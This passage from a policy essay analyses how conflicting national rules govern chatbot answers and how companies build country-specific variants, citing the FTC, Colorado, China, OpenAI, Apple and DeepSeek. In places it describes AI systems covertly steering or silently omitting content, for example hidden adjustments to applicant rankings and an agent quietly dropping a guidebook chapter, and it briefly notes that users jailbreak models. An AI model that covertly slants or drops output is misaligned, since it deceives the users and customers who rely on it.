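In a *strict conflict*, two governments claim reach over the same exchange and no response satisfies both, so variants cannot help. The company must disobey one of the governments or withdraw the service. In every other conflict, some response satisfies all the governments concerned, and a variant can give it, provided that the company can build the variant and can tell which states have reach.

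Two states will often both accept a refusal to answer. The AI system can then comply with both states' prohibitions by refusing, however different the prohibitions are. A strict conflict arises only if at least one government demands an answer or punishes the lack of one.

The definition simplifies real requirements in two ways. Governments seldom publish the full set Aᵢ(x), so developers have to guess which answers it includes. Some rules also apply to a model's answers as a group. A model can give a few forbidden answers and still meet China's 90% pass mark, and it can exceed China's 5% reference ceiling on refusals even if each refusal was justified. A model that refused whatever any government disliked might satisfy every rule about single answers and still exceed the ceiling.

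### Nested and crossing requirements

Two requirements are *nested* if one is stricter throughout, meaning that A₁(x) lies inside A₂(x) for every x. For example, one country might ban all sexual images and another only those of people who have not consented. A model that meets the broader ban meets both, although users in the more permissive country lose access to images that their own law allows.

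Requirements are *crossing* if each forbids something that the other allows or demands. Suppose one state forbids jokes about religion but allows jokes about the president, and its neighbour does the reverse. Neither state is stricter on both topics, but a uniform model can comply with both states by avoiding both kinds of joke. A uniform model fails only when no behaviour satisfies both requirements, as when each of two states requires the model to describe the same island as that state's territory.

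| Relation between two requirements | One uniform model | Regional variants |
|---|---|---|
| Nested | Complies by meeting the stricter rule | Comply |
| Crossing, but with a shared response to every request | Complies by staying within the overlap | Comply |
| Crossing, with no shared response to some request | Cannot comply | Comply, unless both states have reach over the same exchange |

### A question about 1989

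In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters and bystanders in Beijing while clearing a student-led movement from Tiananmen Square. Estimates of the dead range from a few hundred to several thousand. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how many people the army killed.

Neither the Chinese standard nor the American procurement memorandum explicitly addresses this question, so the table below is based on their general terms. These are the Chinese standard's listed risks of harming the national image and inciting subversion, and the American memorandum's duties to prioritise historical accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.

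| Response | Chinese rules for public services | US truth-seeking principle |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the range of estimates and explains why the true figure is unknown | Almost certainly unacceptable | Acceptable |
| Declines to discuss the subject | Acceptable, and probably expected | Unclear |
| Describes a lawful operation against rioters and omits the civilian dead | Probably acceptable | Unacceptable |
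| Reports that the authorities ended the protests by force, without a figure | Doubtful | Doubtful |

Each government accepts some responses that the other rejects. Whether any response can satisfy both depends mainly on whether a refusal to answer is acceptable. The American principle requires a model to be truthful when answering factual questions, and a refusal contains no falsehood. But an agency could reasonably decide that a model that refuses to discuss a well-documented massacre does not prioritise historical accuracy.

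If agencies accepted refusals, one uniform model could satisfy both governments by refusing everywhere, but American officials would lose an answer that their own rules allow. If refusals and the vaguer answer both failed, no uniform model could comply.

Separate variants would still satisfy both governments in nearly every case. The Chinese filing rules cover services offered to the public in China, and the American principle covers models that federal agencies buy, so the company can offer a variant that refuses the question to the Chinese public and sell one that answers it to American agencies. Even an American diplomat in Beijing could probably use an agency's internal chatbot without creating a strict conflict, because the agency does not offer it to the Chinese public.

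A strict conflict would need a more unusual arrangement. Suppose the American embassy bought a chatbot for its website to answer questions from Chinese visitors. The chatbot would be a federal purchase and, plausibly, a public service in China. If a visitor asked about 1989 and the agency would not accept a refusal, no response would satisfy both governments.

### Travellers, shared answers, agents and downloads

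A company may need to know more than where a user is. If a student from Shanghai opens a Chinese chatbot in Paris, China might claim jurisdiction because the provider and her account are Chinese, and France might claim it because she is in France. This would not be a strict conflict, because France has no rule that compels a chatbot to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, so a refusal would satisfy both. But if China claimed jurisdiction over its nationals everywhere, varying the chatbot by location would not be enough to comply, and the company would have to learn each user's nationality. The definition accepts such claims as governments make them, whether or not a court would uphold them.

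A firm with staff in both countries faces a different problem, because people in both may read the same answer. Suppose an analyst in Chicago asks the firm's chatbot for a history of modern Beijing, and the answer appears in a workspace that her colleague in Shanghai also reads. If each government claimed authority over whatever its residents read at work, that answer would have to satisfy both. The firm could show each office its own version, but colleagues would then be working from different histories. China's filing rules may not apply to a purely internal tool, which makes the problem less likely in practice.

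AI agents, systems that carry out tasks as well as answer questions, can act in one country for a user in another. For an agent, each member of Aᵢ(x) is a whole course of action. Suppose a publisher in Chicago tells its agent to write a guidebook to Beijing and upload it to a Chinese online bookshop. Uploading the chapter on 1989 may break Chinese rules. Silently dropping the chapter would follow those rules but mislead the publisher. The agent could also stop and tell the publisher that the shop is unlikely to accept the chapter, which would follow the rules without deceiving anyone. An agent has more ways to comply than a chatbot limited to one reply, because it can check with its user before it acts.

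When a model's weights are open, meaning anyone may download and run them, whether two approvals can both be met depends on whom the governments regulate. The developer publishes the same weights for every country, but anyone who runs a copy can adapt it. China's filing rules apply to the company that offers the service, so that company has to adapt its copy. If two governments instead regulated the publication of weights, each would be approving a whole model, and the developer would need one model that both accepted. It could then face a strict conflict even if no conversation fell under both governments.

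### Penalties for obeying a foreign government

A government may object to the reason for a response as well as to the response itself. The same refusal might be lawful if it is the company's own policy but unlawful if it is an undisclosed concession to another state.

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), applied this idea to foreign law in letters to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and X. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. The letters concerned online platforms and encryption and did not mention AI, but several of the recipients also offer chatbots, which Section 5 covers too.

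Ferguson had in mind the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act. He argued that American consumers do not reasonably expect a company to censor them "to appease a foreign power", so a company that does so may deceive them. Failing to disclose the foreign influence prominently might deceive them further. He wrote that it might also be unfair to apply a foreign government's demands to consumers outside its jurisdiction.

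Ferguson objected mainly to uniform policies. He suspected that companies would apply foreign rules to Americans, even where the foreign government had not required it, because one policy is simpler to run than several. Skadden's *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, places the letters in a wider dispute between the American and European governments over the scope of European regulation.

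A company can meet Ferguson's demand by offering variants of its system that apply European rules only to Europeans. A strict conflict would arise only if a European government claimed authority over what Americans read at home. Ferguson cited a report in which congressional staff accuse the EU of encouraging censorship outside Europe, but he also acknowledged that foreign demands do not always technically extend to Americans.

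The letters also leave unclear how they apply to travellers. Ferguson's point about unfairness concerns consumers outside the foreign jurisdiction, which seems to exclude an American on holiday in Paris, but he did not limit his point about deception in this way. He imposed no penalty in the letters, but asked each company to arrange a meeting with his office.

### A federal and a state government in dispute

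The FTC has since used Section 5 in a similar way against American states. Variants cannot solve this kind of conflict as they can between countries, because a company can offer different variants in Colorado and Wyoming, but federal law applies to users in both. Also unlike a conflict between countries, this one has a rule for resolving it. Federal law overrides, or *preempts*, state law that conflicts with it, and courts decide whether the two conflict.

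Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 started the process by giving the FTC 90 days to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models", as quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026). The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, almost four months late, after a 2–0 vote, and invited comments until 31 July.

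The president's order had singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 as a law that could "force AI models to produce false results", according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). That act required developers and the businesses that use their systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment and housing. Colorado had already repealed those rules by the time the FTC published its proposal, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

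The governor signed the replacement in May 2026. It moves away from broad risk management towards disclosure and consumer rights (Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*), and it covers automated systems that help make consequential decisions about people. A developer may still be liable under existing anti-discrimination law. Developers and users share liability according to fault, and only for a system's intended use (the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). The FTC objected to the new law too, because a developer might be liable for discrimination resulting from a customer's use of its product.

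Suppose an employer in Denver buys a system that ranks job applicants. The developer fears a discrimination claim, so it adjusts the rankings to reduce differences between groups and does not tell the employer. According to the FTC, AI companies have led customers to expect outputs that pursue the customer's own objectives as accurately as the technology allows, so the employer believes the ranking reflects only its own hiring criteria. The FTC would consider the hidden adjustment deceptive because it defeats that expectation in a way that matters to the purchase. In its view, the developer's wish to comply with Colorado law is no excuse, and federal law preempts a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers because such a law conflicts with Section 5.

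The FTC distinguishes such steering from ordinary errors. A company does not violate Section 5 when its model invents a fact because of technical limits, but it might if it misrepresented how often this happens.

The last step in the FTC's reasoning is the weakest, because it depends on a state law that requires deception. ICLE knew of no state AI law that would force a company to violate Section 5. The FTC predicted only that a company might suppress accuracy to avoid liability and then conceal that it had done so. Colorado's law, as its sponsors describe it, penalises discrimination and leaves developers to decide how to avoid it.

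The FTC also assumes that a less discriminatory ranking is less accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center calls this false. If a system has learned from a company that used to undervalue women, a correction may bring its rankings closer to the applicants' actual ability. Colorado and the FTC would then both accept the corrected ranking. The FTC's concern would have more force if a developer gave up some predictive accuracy to reduce a difference between groups.

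### Whether disclosure removes the conflict

The FTC accepts that a company may avoid liability by telling users truthfully what its system aims to do. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* describes this as at least one way to comply with both Section 5 and Colorado's law. The company would disclose, clearly and persistently, that its system puts compliance with state law ahead of the accuracy consumers expect.

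This works because each response can be treated as a pair (y, d), where y is the ranking and d is what the company tells the employer about how it produced the ranking. Colorado's anti-discrimination rule restricts y. The FTC's deception rule restricts how y relates to d, because it forbids rankings that differ from what the company has led the employer to expect. A non-discriminatory ranking with an honest explanation satisfies both rules. The conflict looked strict only because the response had been defined as the ranking alone.

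Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, makes the same argument in legal terms. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, argues that a company is liable for a mismatch between what it says it does and what it does, rather than for the design itself. A company can therefore comply with both governments by following a valid Colorado law and disclosing that it does so.

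ICLE contrasts this with *PLIVA v. Mensing*, a Supreme Court case about labels on generic drugs. State law required the manufacturers to change their labels, but federal law barred them from doing so on their own. This was a strict conflict because the manufacturers could not satisfy both, so federal law preempted the claims against them. A Stanford Law School commentary describes the FTC's proposal as creating a "collision" between federal and state obligations, but that word is too strong if an honest notice is enough.

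The notice has to be effective, which may be difficult. A sentence buried in the terms of service will probably not be enough, nor will a single warning that later advertising obscures. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, the further a system departs from what users would assume, the more visible the notice must be. Arnold & Porter ask whether a general statement that outputs comply with anti-discrimination law would be enough, and how the duty would apply when a customer modifies a system that another company built. The FTC has in mind the expectations of a company's customers and also those of people on whom the company uses the system, such as employees, who may never see a notice that the developer shows to the buyer.

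Disclosure does not help when both governments care about y itself. Under the truth-seeking principle, a federal agency does not have to accept a false account of 1989 just because the developer admits that China required it. Disclosure also fails if one government forbids it. If a Chinese service told users that it omits events the government does not want discussed, that notice might itself harm the national image. The FTC could then demand that American users see a notice that China prohibited, and the conflict would be strict wherever both governments claimed jurisdiction.

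Disclosure could also be less useful against a claim of unfairness. Ferguson suggested in his letters that applying foreign censorship to Americans might be unfair, whereas the 2026 proposal takes no position on unfairness. To be unfair, a practice must cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A notice helps if it lets consumers choose another service, but it does not automatically make the practice fair.

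### Objections to the FTC's proposal

Critics object that the proposal would give the FTC power over opinions. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital-rights group, argues that it violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech by letting the agency decide which outputs are accurate enough. ICLE argues that AI companies exercise editorial judgment when they choose training data and set policies for outputs, and that the government is not allowed to rebalance private speech it considers skewed.

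ICLE cites a 2014 case in which a federal court in New York considered a claim that Baidu, a Chinese search engine, had censored pro-democracy speech. The court held that applying a New York public-accommodations law to Baidu would conflict with its editorial discretion. If courts extend that reasoning to chatbots, the First Amendment might protect a company whose model refuses to discuss 1989 with users in New York, but it would not necessarily protect the company if it told those users that the model had no such restriction.

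Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC would probably reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. This reply is persuasive for specific claims, such as a promise that a hiring system makes no adjustment between groups, but less so for the slogans the FTC relied on, such as "Meet your thinking partner", which Sayyed regards as advertising that nobody takes literally. Sayyed also finds the proposal one-sided. Its examples of deceptive steering concern equity and "left-wing ideology", while it exempts some safety and cybersecurity restrictions. An undisclosed safety refusal also keeps users from getting what they asked for, so a neutral rule would treat both kinds of steering alike unless consumers expect only one of them.

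There are also doubts about Section 5. To prove deception, the FTC must show a representation, omission or practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. Sayyed accepts that consumers may rely heavily on AI outputs, but he does not think this shows what they believe about a model's training objectives. ICLE points out that the major companies warn users about errors. These warnings only partly answer the FTC, because knowing that a model makes mistakes is different from knowing that its developer steers it on purpose. Deception is also harder to prove when users ask for advice or creative writing, because there is no single accurate answer to measure the distortion against.

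The preemption claim faces the most serious legal obstacles. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy think tank, argues that Section 5 does not expressly preempt state law, and that state consumer-protection laws stand unless they and federal law cannot both apply. Jung, in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, adds that to preempt state law the FTC would need a lengthy rulemaking, not just a policy statement. Sayyed expects courts to give the agency's view little weight.

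The FTC could also argue that Colorado's law obstructs the purpose of federal law, which can be grounds for preemption even when a company can obey both. Arnold & Porter suggest the FTC could say the Colorado law encourages hidden steering by pressing developers to make changes that are hard to disclose fully. Sayyed answers that the burden of disclosure is not enough to create a conflict. ICLE adds that Section 5 has long operated alongside state consumer law, which makes it hard to infer that Congress meant to displace it.

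The FTC's position is much stronger if narrowed to the claim that compliance with state law is no defence to deceiving customers. Sayyed and ICLE both accept that the agency could say this. A developer that altered its rankings for Colorado without telling customers could then be liable under Section 5, while Colorado's law remained fully valid.

EFF also warns that a vague policy could lead to jawboning, the informal pressure described earlier. A company that does not know what counts as ideological steering might change its model to avoid an investigation, even if the FTC would have lost in court.

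### After the comment period

The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on 31 July 2026. A month later the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. Even a final version would explain how the agency intends to enforce existing law and would not create new duties by itself.

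Colorado is still preparing its own new law, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The state's attorney general published draft rules in August and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Business groups have asked him to revisit the rules, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time left to prepare (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). Mills also reports that enforcement is suspended because of a suit xAI brought in April against the earlier act, which makes the timetable uncertain.

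## Making one model behave differently by country

A company can satisfy governments that want different answers by offering regional variants, provided it can build them and get each one to the right users. Some variants differ from the original by a few sentences of instructions, while others run on another company's model. OpenAI, Apple and DeepSeek have all worked on country-specific products since 2025, and each has changed a different part of the product.

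### How a company builds a variant

Suppose a chatbot company starts operating in a kingdom where insulting the king is a crime. Its chatbot writes jokes about any monarch on request, and the company wants it to stop doing so only in that kingdom.

The company must first work out which users are in the kingdom. The usual clue is the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and normally reveals the country, although users can disguise their location by routing their traffic through a server abroad. The company can also use the language of the request, the country on the user's account or the place where the user bought the device. Each method identifies a slightly different group of people. DeepSeek's *Formulario impegni* (2025), a list of promises to Italy's competition authority, uses two of them. Anyone with an Italian IP address gets terms of use in Italian, and anyone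 who writes in Italian gets an Italian warning about errors, wherever they are. A German tourist typing in German in Rome therefore gets the Italian terms but not the warning.

The easiest way to change the model's answers is to add a local instruction to the system prompt, such as "Do not mock the king, and explain that local law forbids it." This takes minutes, but the model has to interpret the instruction in every conversation. It may refuse to describe a past king's failed wars, or write a mocking sketch of the current king when a user asks for one about an unnamed man with a crown.

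A filter can catch some of these failures. A list of banned words would miss an insult to "the man with a crown" and might block a recipe for king prawns. A second model trained to recognise insults would do better, but it would use computing power on every message and also make mistakes.

If too many errors remain, the company can fine-tune a copy of the model. Staff write example requests with the answers they want, train the copy on them and direct the kingdom's users to it. Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI adapts ChatGPT through such later training because retraining a whole model for each market would cost too much. A small amount of material can be enough, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media. The side effects are hard to predict. For example, a model trained never to mock the king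 may also become deferential about the prime minister. The company also has to repeat the work whenever it releases a new model.

Training a separate model gives the most control because the developer can choose the data from the start, but few countries or companies can afford to build a very capable one. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has spent years on models that are proficient in Arabic and reflect its culture, Albergotti writes, but the most capable models still come from the United States and China.

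The company can also withdraw its model from the kingdom and send requests to a local firm's model that the authorities already accept. The local firm then deals with the rules about the king, and the foreign company loses most of its control over the answers.

The ratings below are judgments from how each method works, not measurements.

| Method | Cost | Reliability | What the user can see | Ease of reversal |
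|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local instructions | Very low | Varies with wording and persistence of the user | Little, unless the model explains its refusal | Immediate |
| Filter | Low to moderate | Good on known content, poor on new phrasing | A blocked answer, if the company chooses to show it | Immediate |
| Fine-tuned copy | Moderate, and again for each new model | More consistent, with possible side effects on other subjects | Almost nothing | Easy if the company keeps the original |
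| Separate model | Very high | Depends on the developer's skill and data | The brand, at most | Slow |
| Local partner's model | Moderate, plus the price of the partnership | Depends on the partner | The partner's name, if shown | Slow, because of contracts and permits |

None of these methods is fully reliable. Albergotti points out that language models are somewhat unpredictable and that users can jailbreak them (trick them into ignoring their restrictions). Legal promises can also make a technically simple change hard to undo. For example, DeepSeek's Italian warning is a line of text on a web page, but the company promised to keep it there indefinitely.

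### What OpenAI allows governments to change

On 6 February 2026 OpenAI published its rules for country versions of its models in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. The company argues that few countries can develop frontier models, the most capable kind, and that the rest want an existing model adapted to their language, laws and norms. It offers these versions through a programme called OpenAI for Countries, and aimed to pursue ten projects with countries or regions in the first phase.

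Some of the rules, which OpenAI calls red lines, apply to every deployment of its models. The company will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It will not allow anyone to use them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, to undermine human autonomy, or to erode participation in civic processes. It also commits to protecting people's privacy when they use its models.

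OpenAI makes further promises only for first-party products, such as ChatGPT, which it provides directly to consumers. Users of these products should have easy access to trustworthy information that bears on safety. Localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each response must show the user what type of information is missing and why, without disclosing the information itself. The product must also identify anything OpenAI has added.

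The promise about balance is hard to reconcile with the promise about omissions. Leaving the death toll out of an account of a massacre changes the balance of facts, even with a notice attached. OpenAI presumably means that it may omit facts where the law requires it, if it discloses the omission, but may not substitute the government's version and present that as neutral.

The promised notices also affect the choice of method. A filter can record that it removed a paragraph, so the service can display a notice, but a model fine-tuned to avoid a subject never drafts the paragraph and leaves no such record. To keep its promise, OpenAI would have to apply legal restrictions mainly through filters and explicit instructions, or train the model to announce its omissions and then check that it does. In a country that prohibits the notice itself, OpenAI would have to break its promise or withhold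 the product.

### The Estonian edition

The localised product that OpenAI describes in its policy is a ChatGPT for students in Estonia, a pilot that uses the country's curricula and teaching methods. OpenAI's *Edu for Countries* reports that it reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in its first year, across public universities and secondary schools. The University of Tartu and Stanford are working with the company to study how AI affects learning among 20,000 students. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026) reports that the programme gave free chatbots to nearly 20,000 pupils in the 10th and 11th grades. Officials had concluded that they could not realistically ban chatbots from homework.

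Estonia did want to change what the model favours. An ordinary chatbot will write a pupil's essay when asked, but the organisers of AI Leap, the national programme, want pupils to direct their own learning. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* describes this approach as built into the product, which OpenAI's scientists developed with Estonian scientists. One of the programme's leaders also gave a political reason for taking part, arguing in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that if the country did not steer AI in its schools, the market and private companies would.

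This is an easy case for OpenAI's policy. Suppose one tutor asks a pupil to attempt the next step before showing it, and another hands over the solution. The two tutors have different values, but both can give the same account of the Second World War.

### The reported Emirati edition

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported for the news site Semafor that the company was working on a ChatGPT for the UAE with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. OpenAI officials confirmed that they were designing the fine-tuned version for the government's use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content.

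One person who had worked on the project told Albergotti that the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's, though the parties were still settling the details. OpenAI also planned to keep offering its global version in the country, adapted to Emirati law and with messages telling users when the law restricted an answer.

Whether such an edition could fit OpenAI's promises depends on what "a political line" means in practice and whether the edition counts as a first-party consumer product. The table shows how the published wording applies to six things the edition might do when asked about a decision by the ruling family.

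| Behaviour | If the first-party promises apply | If only the red lines apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses formal titles and a respectful tone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Attributes the official position to the government and also reports criticism | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaves out criticism that the law prohibits, and tells the user | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Leaves out the criticism silently | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
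| Presents the official position as established fact | Forbidden | Doubtful, since it might count as manipulation |
| Helps officials identify critics for punishment | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A chatbot for civil servants that a government obtains through G42 does not look like a product that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. If so, the edition could follow the monarchy's line quite closely without breaking a promise. A stricter reading is also possible, because OpenAI says the rules in its Model Spec "apply everywhere our models are deployed" and names objectivity among the binding rules. But its promise that localisation will not override objectivity appears only in the list for first-party products, and a customer who wanted a chatbot that favoured its government more would surely notice that.

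Limiting the edition to officials reduces the harm, since a civil servant who asks for the government's position usually wants just that. But if a ministry used the chatbot to draft school materials or replies to complaints, citizens would read text with the same omissions and see no notice of them.

OpenAI has apparently not announced since then that the edition is in use, but its business in the UAE has grown. The UAE joined the first group of countries in OpenAI's education programme, alongside Estonia. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI after the emirate's crown prince met Sam Altman, the company's chief executive (The National, *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education*, 2026). The agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals,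 Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). Abu Dhabi also began a pilot in which AI helps to check food import applications and officials make the final decisions. That work is unlikely to require the AI to follow a political line, but school history lessons might, and OpenAI would then have to decide whether a ChatGPT that pupils get through a ministry is a first-party product.

### Apple's use of a Chinese partner

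Apple took the most drastic available route in China, where another company's model will answer many of its users' requests. Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features on its devices, first appeared elsewhere in 2024. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple needed local partners and turned to Alibaba and Baidu, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). It also needed more than one clearance. The internet regulator registered the service in July 2026, and by mid-October the industry ministry had issued permits to add Alibaba's Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang models to particular iPhones. On 2 December the public release was still due that month, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026).

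Under the arrangement, Apple's assistant Siri can pass some requests to Qwen. Users can also press "Ask Qwen" about something in the camera's view, or "Compose with Qwen" to generate text. Apple will ask permission before it sends a question, document or image to Qwen, and Alibaba has promised not to train its models on the material (China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026)). Users will therefore know whose model is answering, which most regional variants don't disclose, but they won't necessarily know what the model has left out. OpenAI promises a notice about each omission, whereas Apple's permission request identifies only the supplier.

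According to 闫 (2026), in *Alibaba's Qwen AI model to integrate into Apple Intelligence in landmark partnership*, the Chinese version is for anyone who bought a suitable iPhone in China, or whose device location and Apple account are both set to China. A person's location therefore does not fully determine which version they get. A German visiting Shanghai with a German phone and account would not qualify for the Chinese version, but a Shanghai student who bought her iPhone in China and took it to Paris still would, although French law does not require it.

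Chinese users will also get fewer features. The December release leaves out the image generator Image Playground and the new, more capable Siri. Hüber notes in *Qwen-Chatbot* that EU users did not get the new Siri at first either, so such gaps do not always reflect Chinese law or a dispute about values.

### DeepSeek's promises to Italy

In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it (Opanasenko, in *Italy blocks Chinese chatbot DeepSeek*). On 30 January the regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. D'Ottavio describes the order as urgent and immediately effective (*The Garante imposes a definitive limitation on the processing*). By then DeepSeek had removed its app from the Italian app stores, but its website remained available.

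The competition authority, AGCM, opened a separate case in April 2025 about *hallucinations*, false statements that a model presents as fact. DeepSeek's only general warning, "for reference only", was in English even for people who wrote in Italian. AGCM could not deliver its notice to the company, so it published the notice in its bulletin. By September DeepSeek was attending a hearing and offering remedies. It promised permanent warnings in Italian, translated terms of use and work to reduce hallucinations, and AGCM (2025) accepted these commitments on 16 December. The authority closed the case without finding an infringement, and accepted comparable promises about warnings from the French developer Mistral and the chatbot service NOVA AI (AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026)).

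AGCM's decision used the phrase "first national customisation" for DeepSeek's website, referring to the Italian translation of the terms, though The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) described the outcome as the first country-specific version of the chatbot. Italian users also got their own banner. DeepSeek promised to write question-and-answer pairs to tailor its model to avoid breaches of Italian consumer law, but it described this as part of improving its training in general. AGCM expected fewer hallucinations on average, not a separate Italian model, so any improvement in accuracy should reach users everywhere.

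Italy's demand was also narrower than the ones OpenAI and Apple faced. The authority wanted users to know that answers might be wrong. It did not tell DeepSeek how to answer questions about Chinese politics, and none of DeepSeek's promises covers those questions.

### When variants are still one system

Governments approve a product under a name, and a name can cover very different things. The parts that a company can vary by country fit into one line. If a user in country i sends the request x, the response is

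rᵢ(x) = Fᵢ(M(wᵢ, pᵢ, x))

where M is the model running on weights wᵢ, pᵢ is the system prompt and Fᵢ is the filter. A local instruction changes pᵢ and a new word list changes Fᵢ. Fine-tuning changes wᵢ a little, and a partner's model replaces it entirely. Because the model's output varies between runs, rᵢ(x) is one draw from a range of possible answers.

Shared weights are a poor test of whether two variants are the same system. With the same weights, a model can describe a disputed island as belonging to one state under one system prompt and to its rival under another. Two models with slightly different weights can also give the same answers to every question an official cares about.

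A shared specification is no better as a test, because OpenAI's models do not fully follow its specification, which also permits some local differences. Having the same developer matters for liability, since it determines whom a court can fine, but it is weak evidence of shared values. For example, Apple sells Apple Intelligence in both Shanghai and Chicago, but in Shanghai Alibaba's model will produce many of the answers.

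An approval of values should apply to the whole combination of weights, prompt and filter, because an official who tests a chatbot is testing the output they produce together. The approval can carry over to a variant that differs only in something irrelevant to the test, such as the language of its terms of use. If the prompt or filter differs, results on unrelated subjects are still decent evidence, but the results on politics may no longer hold.

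Updating the weights can change a variant's behaviour even if the company leaves the country-specific parts alone. The new model may interpret the same instruction about the king more loosely or more strictly. In tests on Wikipedia material, GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1.

Officials can check an update without repeating the whole approval. If they put 300 randomly chosen questions to the new version and find no unacceptable answers, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate of unacceptable answers is below 1%, since a higher rate would probably have produced at least one failure. (The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.) That result is reassuring for a school tutor, but a service that answers a million such questions a day could still give nearly 10,000 unacceptable answers daily. The result also gives officials no information about subjects they left out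 of the sample.

The Chinese authorities seem to interpret their approvals narrowly. The July registration covered Apple's service on iPhones, and the October permits covered specific phones and specific Alibaba models. Apple will extend the features to its other platforms only after it gets the necessary approvals, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Narrow approvals keep the product on sale close to the one tested, but they may leave users with an older product until a newer one is approved.

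Approvals may not carry over from one authority to another within the same country either. AGCM asked Italy's communications regulator for an opinion on the case against DeepSeek, because the disputed practice had spread over the internet. The regulator declined to give one, asserted its own authority over the chatbot under the EU's Digital Services Act, and reserved the right to act.

### Arguments over regional variants

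Those who favour variants can point to Estonia, where a tutor that follows the national curriculum and speaks the pupils' language is more useful than one designed around American schools. A country of Estonia's size could not easily build a model as capable as ChatGPT, and giving its pupils a different tutor does not harm pupils elsewhere.

Variants also keep products available where the law would otherwise exclude them. Chinese iPhone owners went without Apple's AI features for two years while Apple sought an arrangement the authorities would accept. A chatbot that won't discuss the king is still very useful to someone who wants help with a tax form or a physics problem. OpenAI's plan for its global ChatGPT in the UAE rests on this reasoning, since most of the product stays the same and users are told when the law affects a response.

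The main objection is that people in different countries will end up with different facts. Two students in different countries who ask the same chatbot about the same protest may get incompatible histories, and each may believe the chatbot is neutral. OpenAI's answer is the notice, which at least warns readers to look elsewhere. The notice works when a paragraph is missing, but much less well when the answer is slanted, because a fine-tuned model can report only true, flattering facts without omitting anything definite enough for a notice to describe.

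Albergotti doubts that governments will control what people learn from AI, because open models are becoming small enough to run on a phone and dissidents could distribute versions that generate criticism of their rulers. The argument is fair for determined users, and it gives companies a commercial reason to limit restrictions. It is weaker for everyone else, since most people will probably use whatever model comes with their phone or school account.

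Critics can also object that each variant makes it easier for the next government to demand its own. Once a company has built a system to detect a country and apply its rules, it can no longer claim that such a request is technically impossible, and adding another country takes little extra work. Defenders can reply that governments already knew companies could do this, having required Facebook, Google and Apple to restrict content for years. A company that publishes its limits can also refuse more easily than one that negotiates each case in private.

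The value of that reply depends on whether OpenAI would keep to its limits when refusing a government could lose it money. OpenAI wrote its own red lines, decides whether an edition crosses them, and expects its approach to evolve. The UAE is an investor as well as a customer. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reported that Altman was seeking a further $50 billion, for which Abu Dhabi might be crucial. This doesn't show that OpenAI has given way on the Emirati edition, but a government with that much to offer can press it to interpret "tone" generously. Outsiders would struggle to detect such a concession because only officials can use the edition.

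## How one government's restrictions reach users elsewhere

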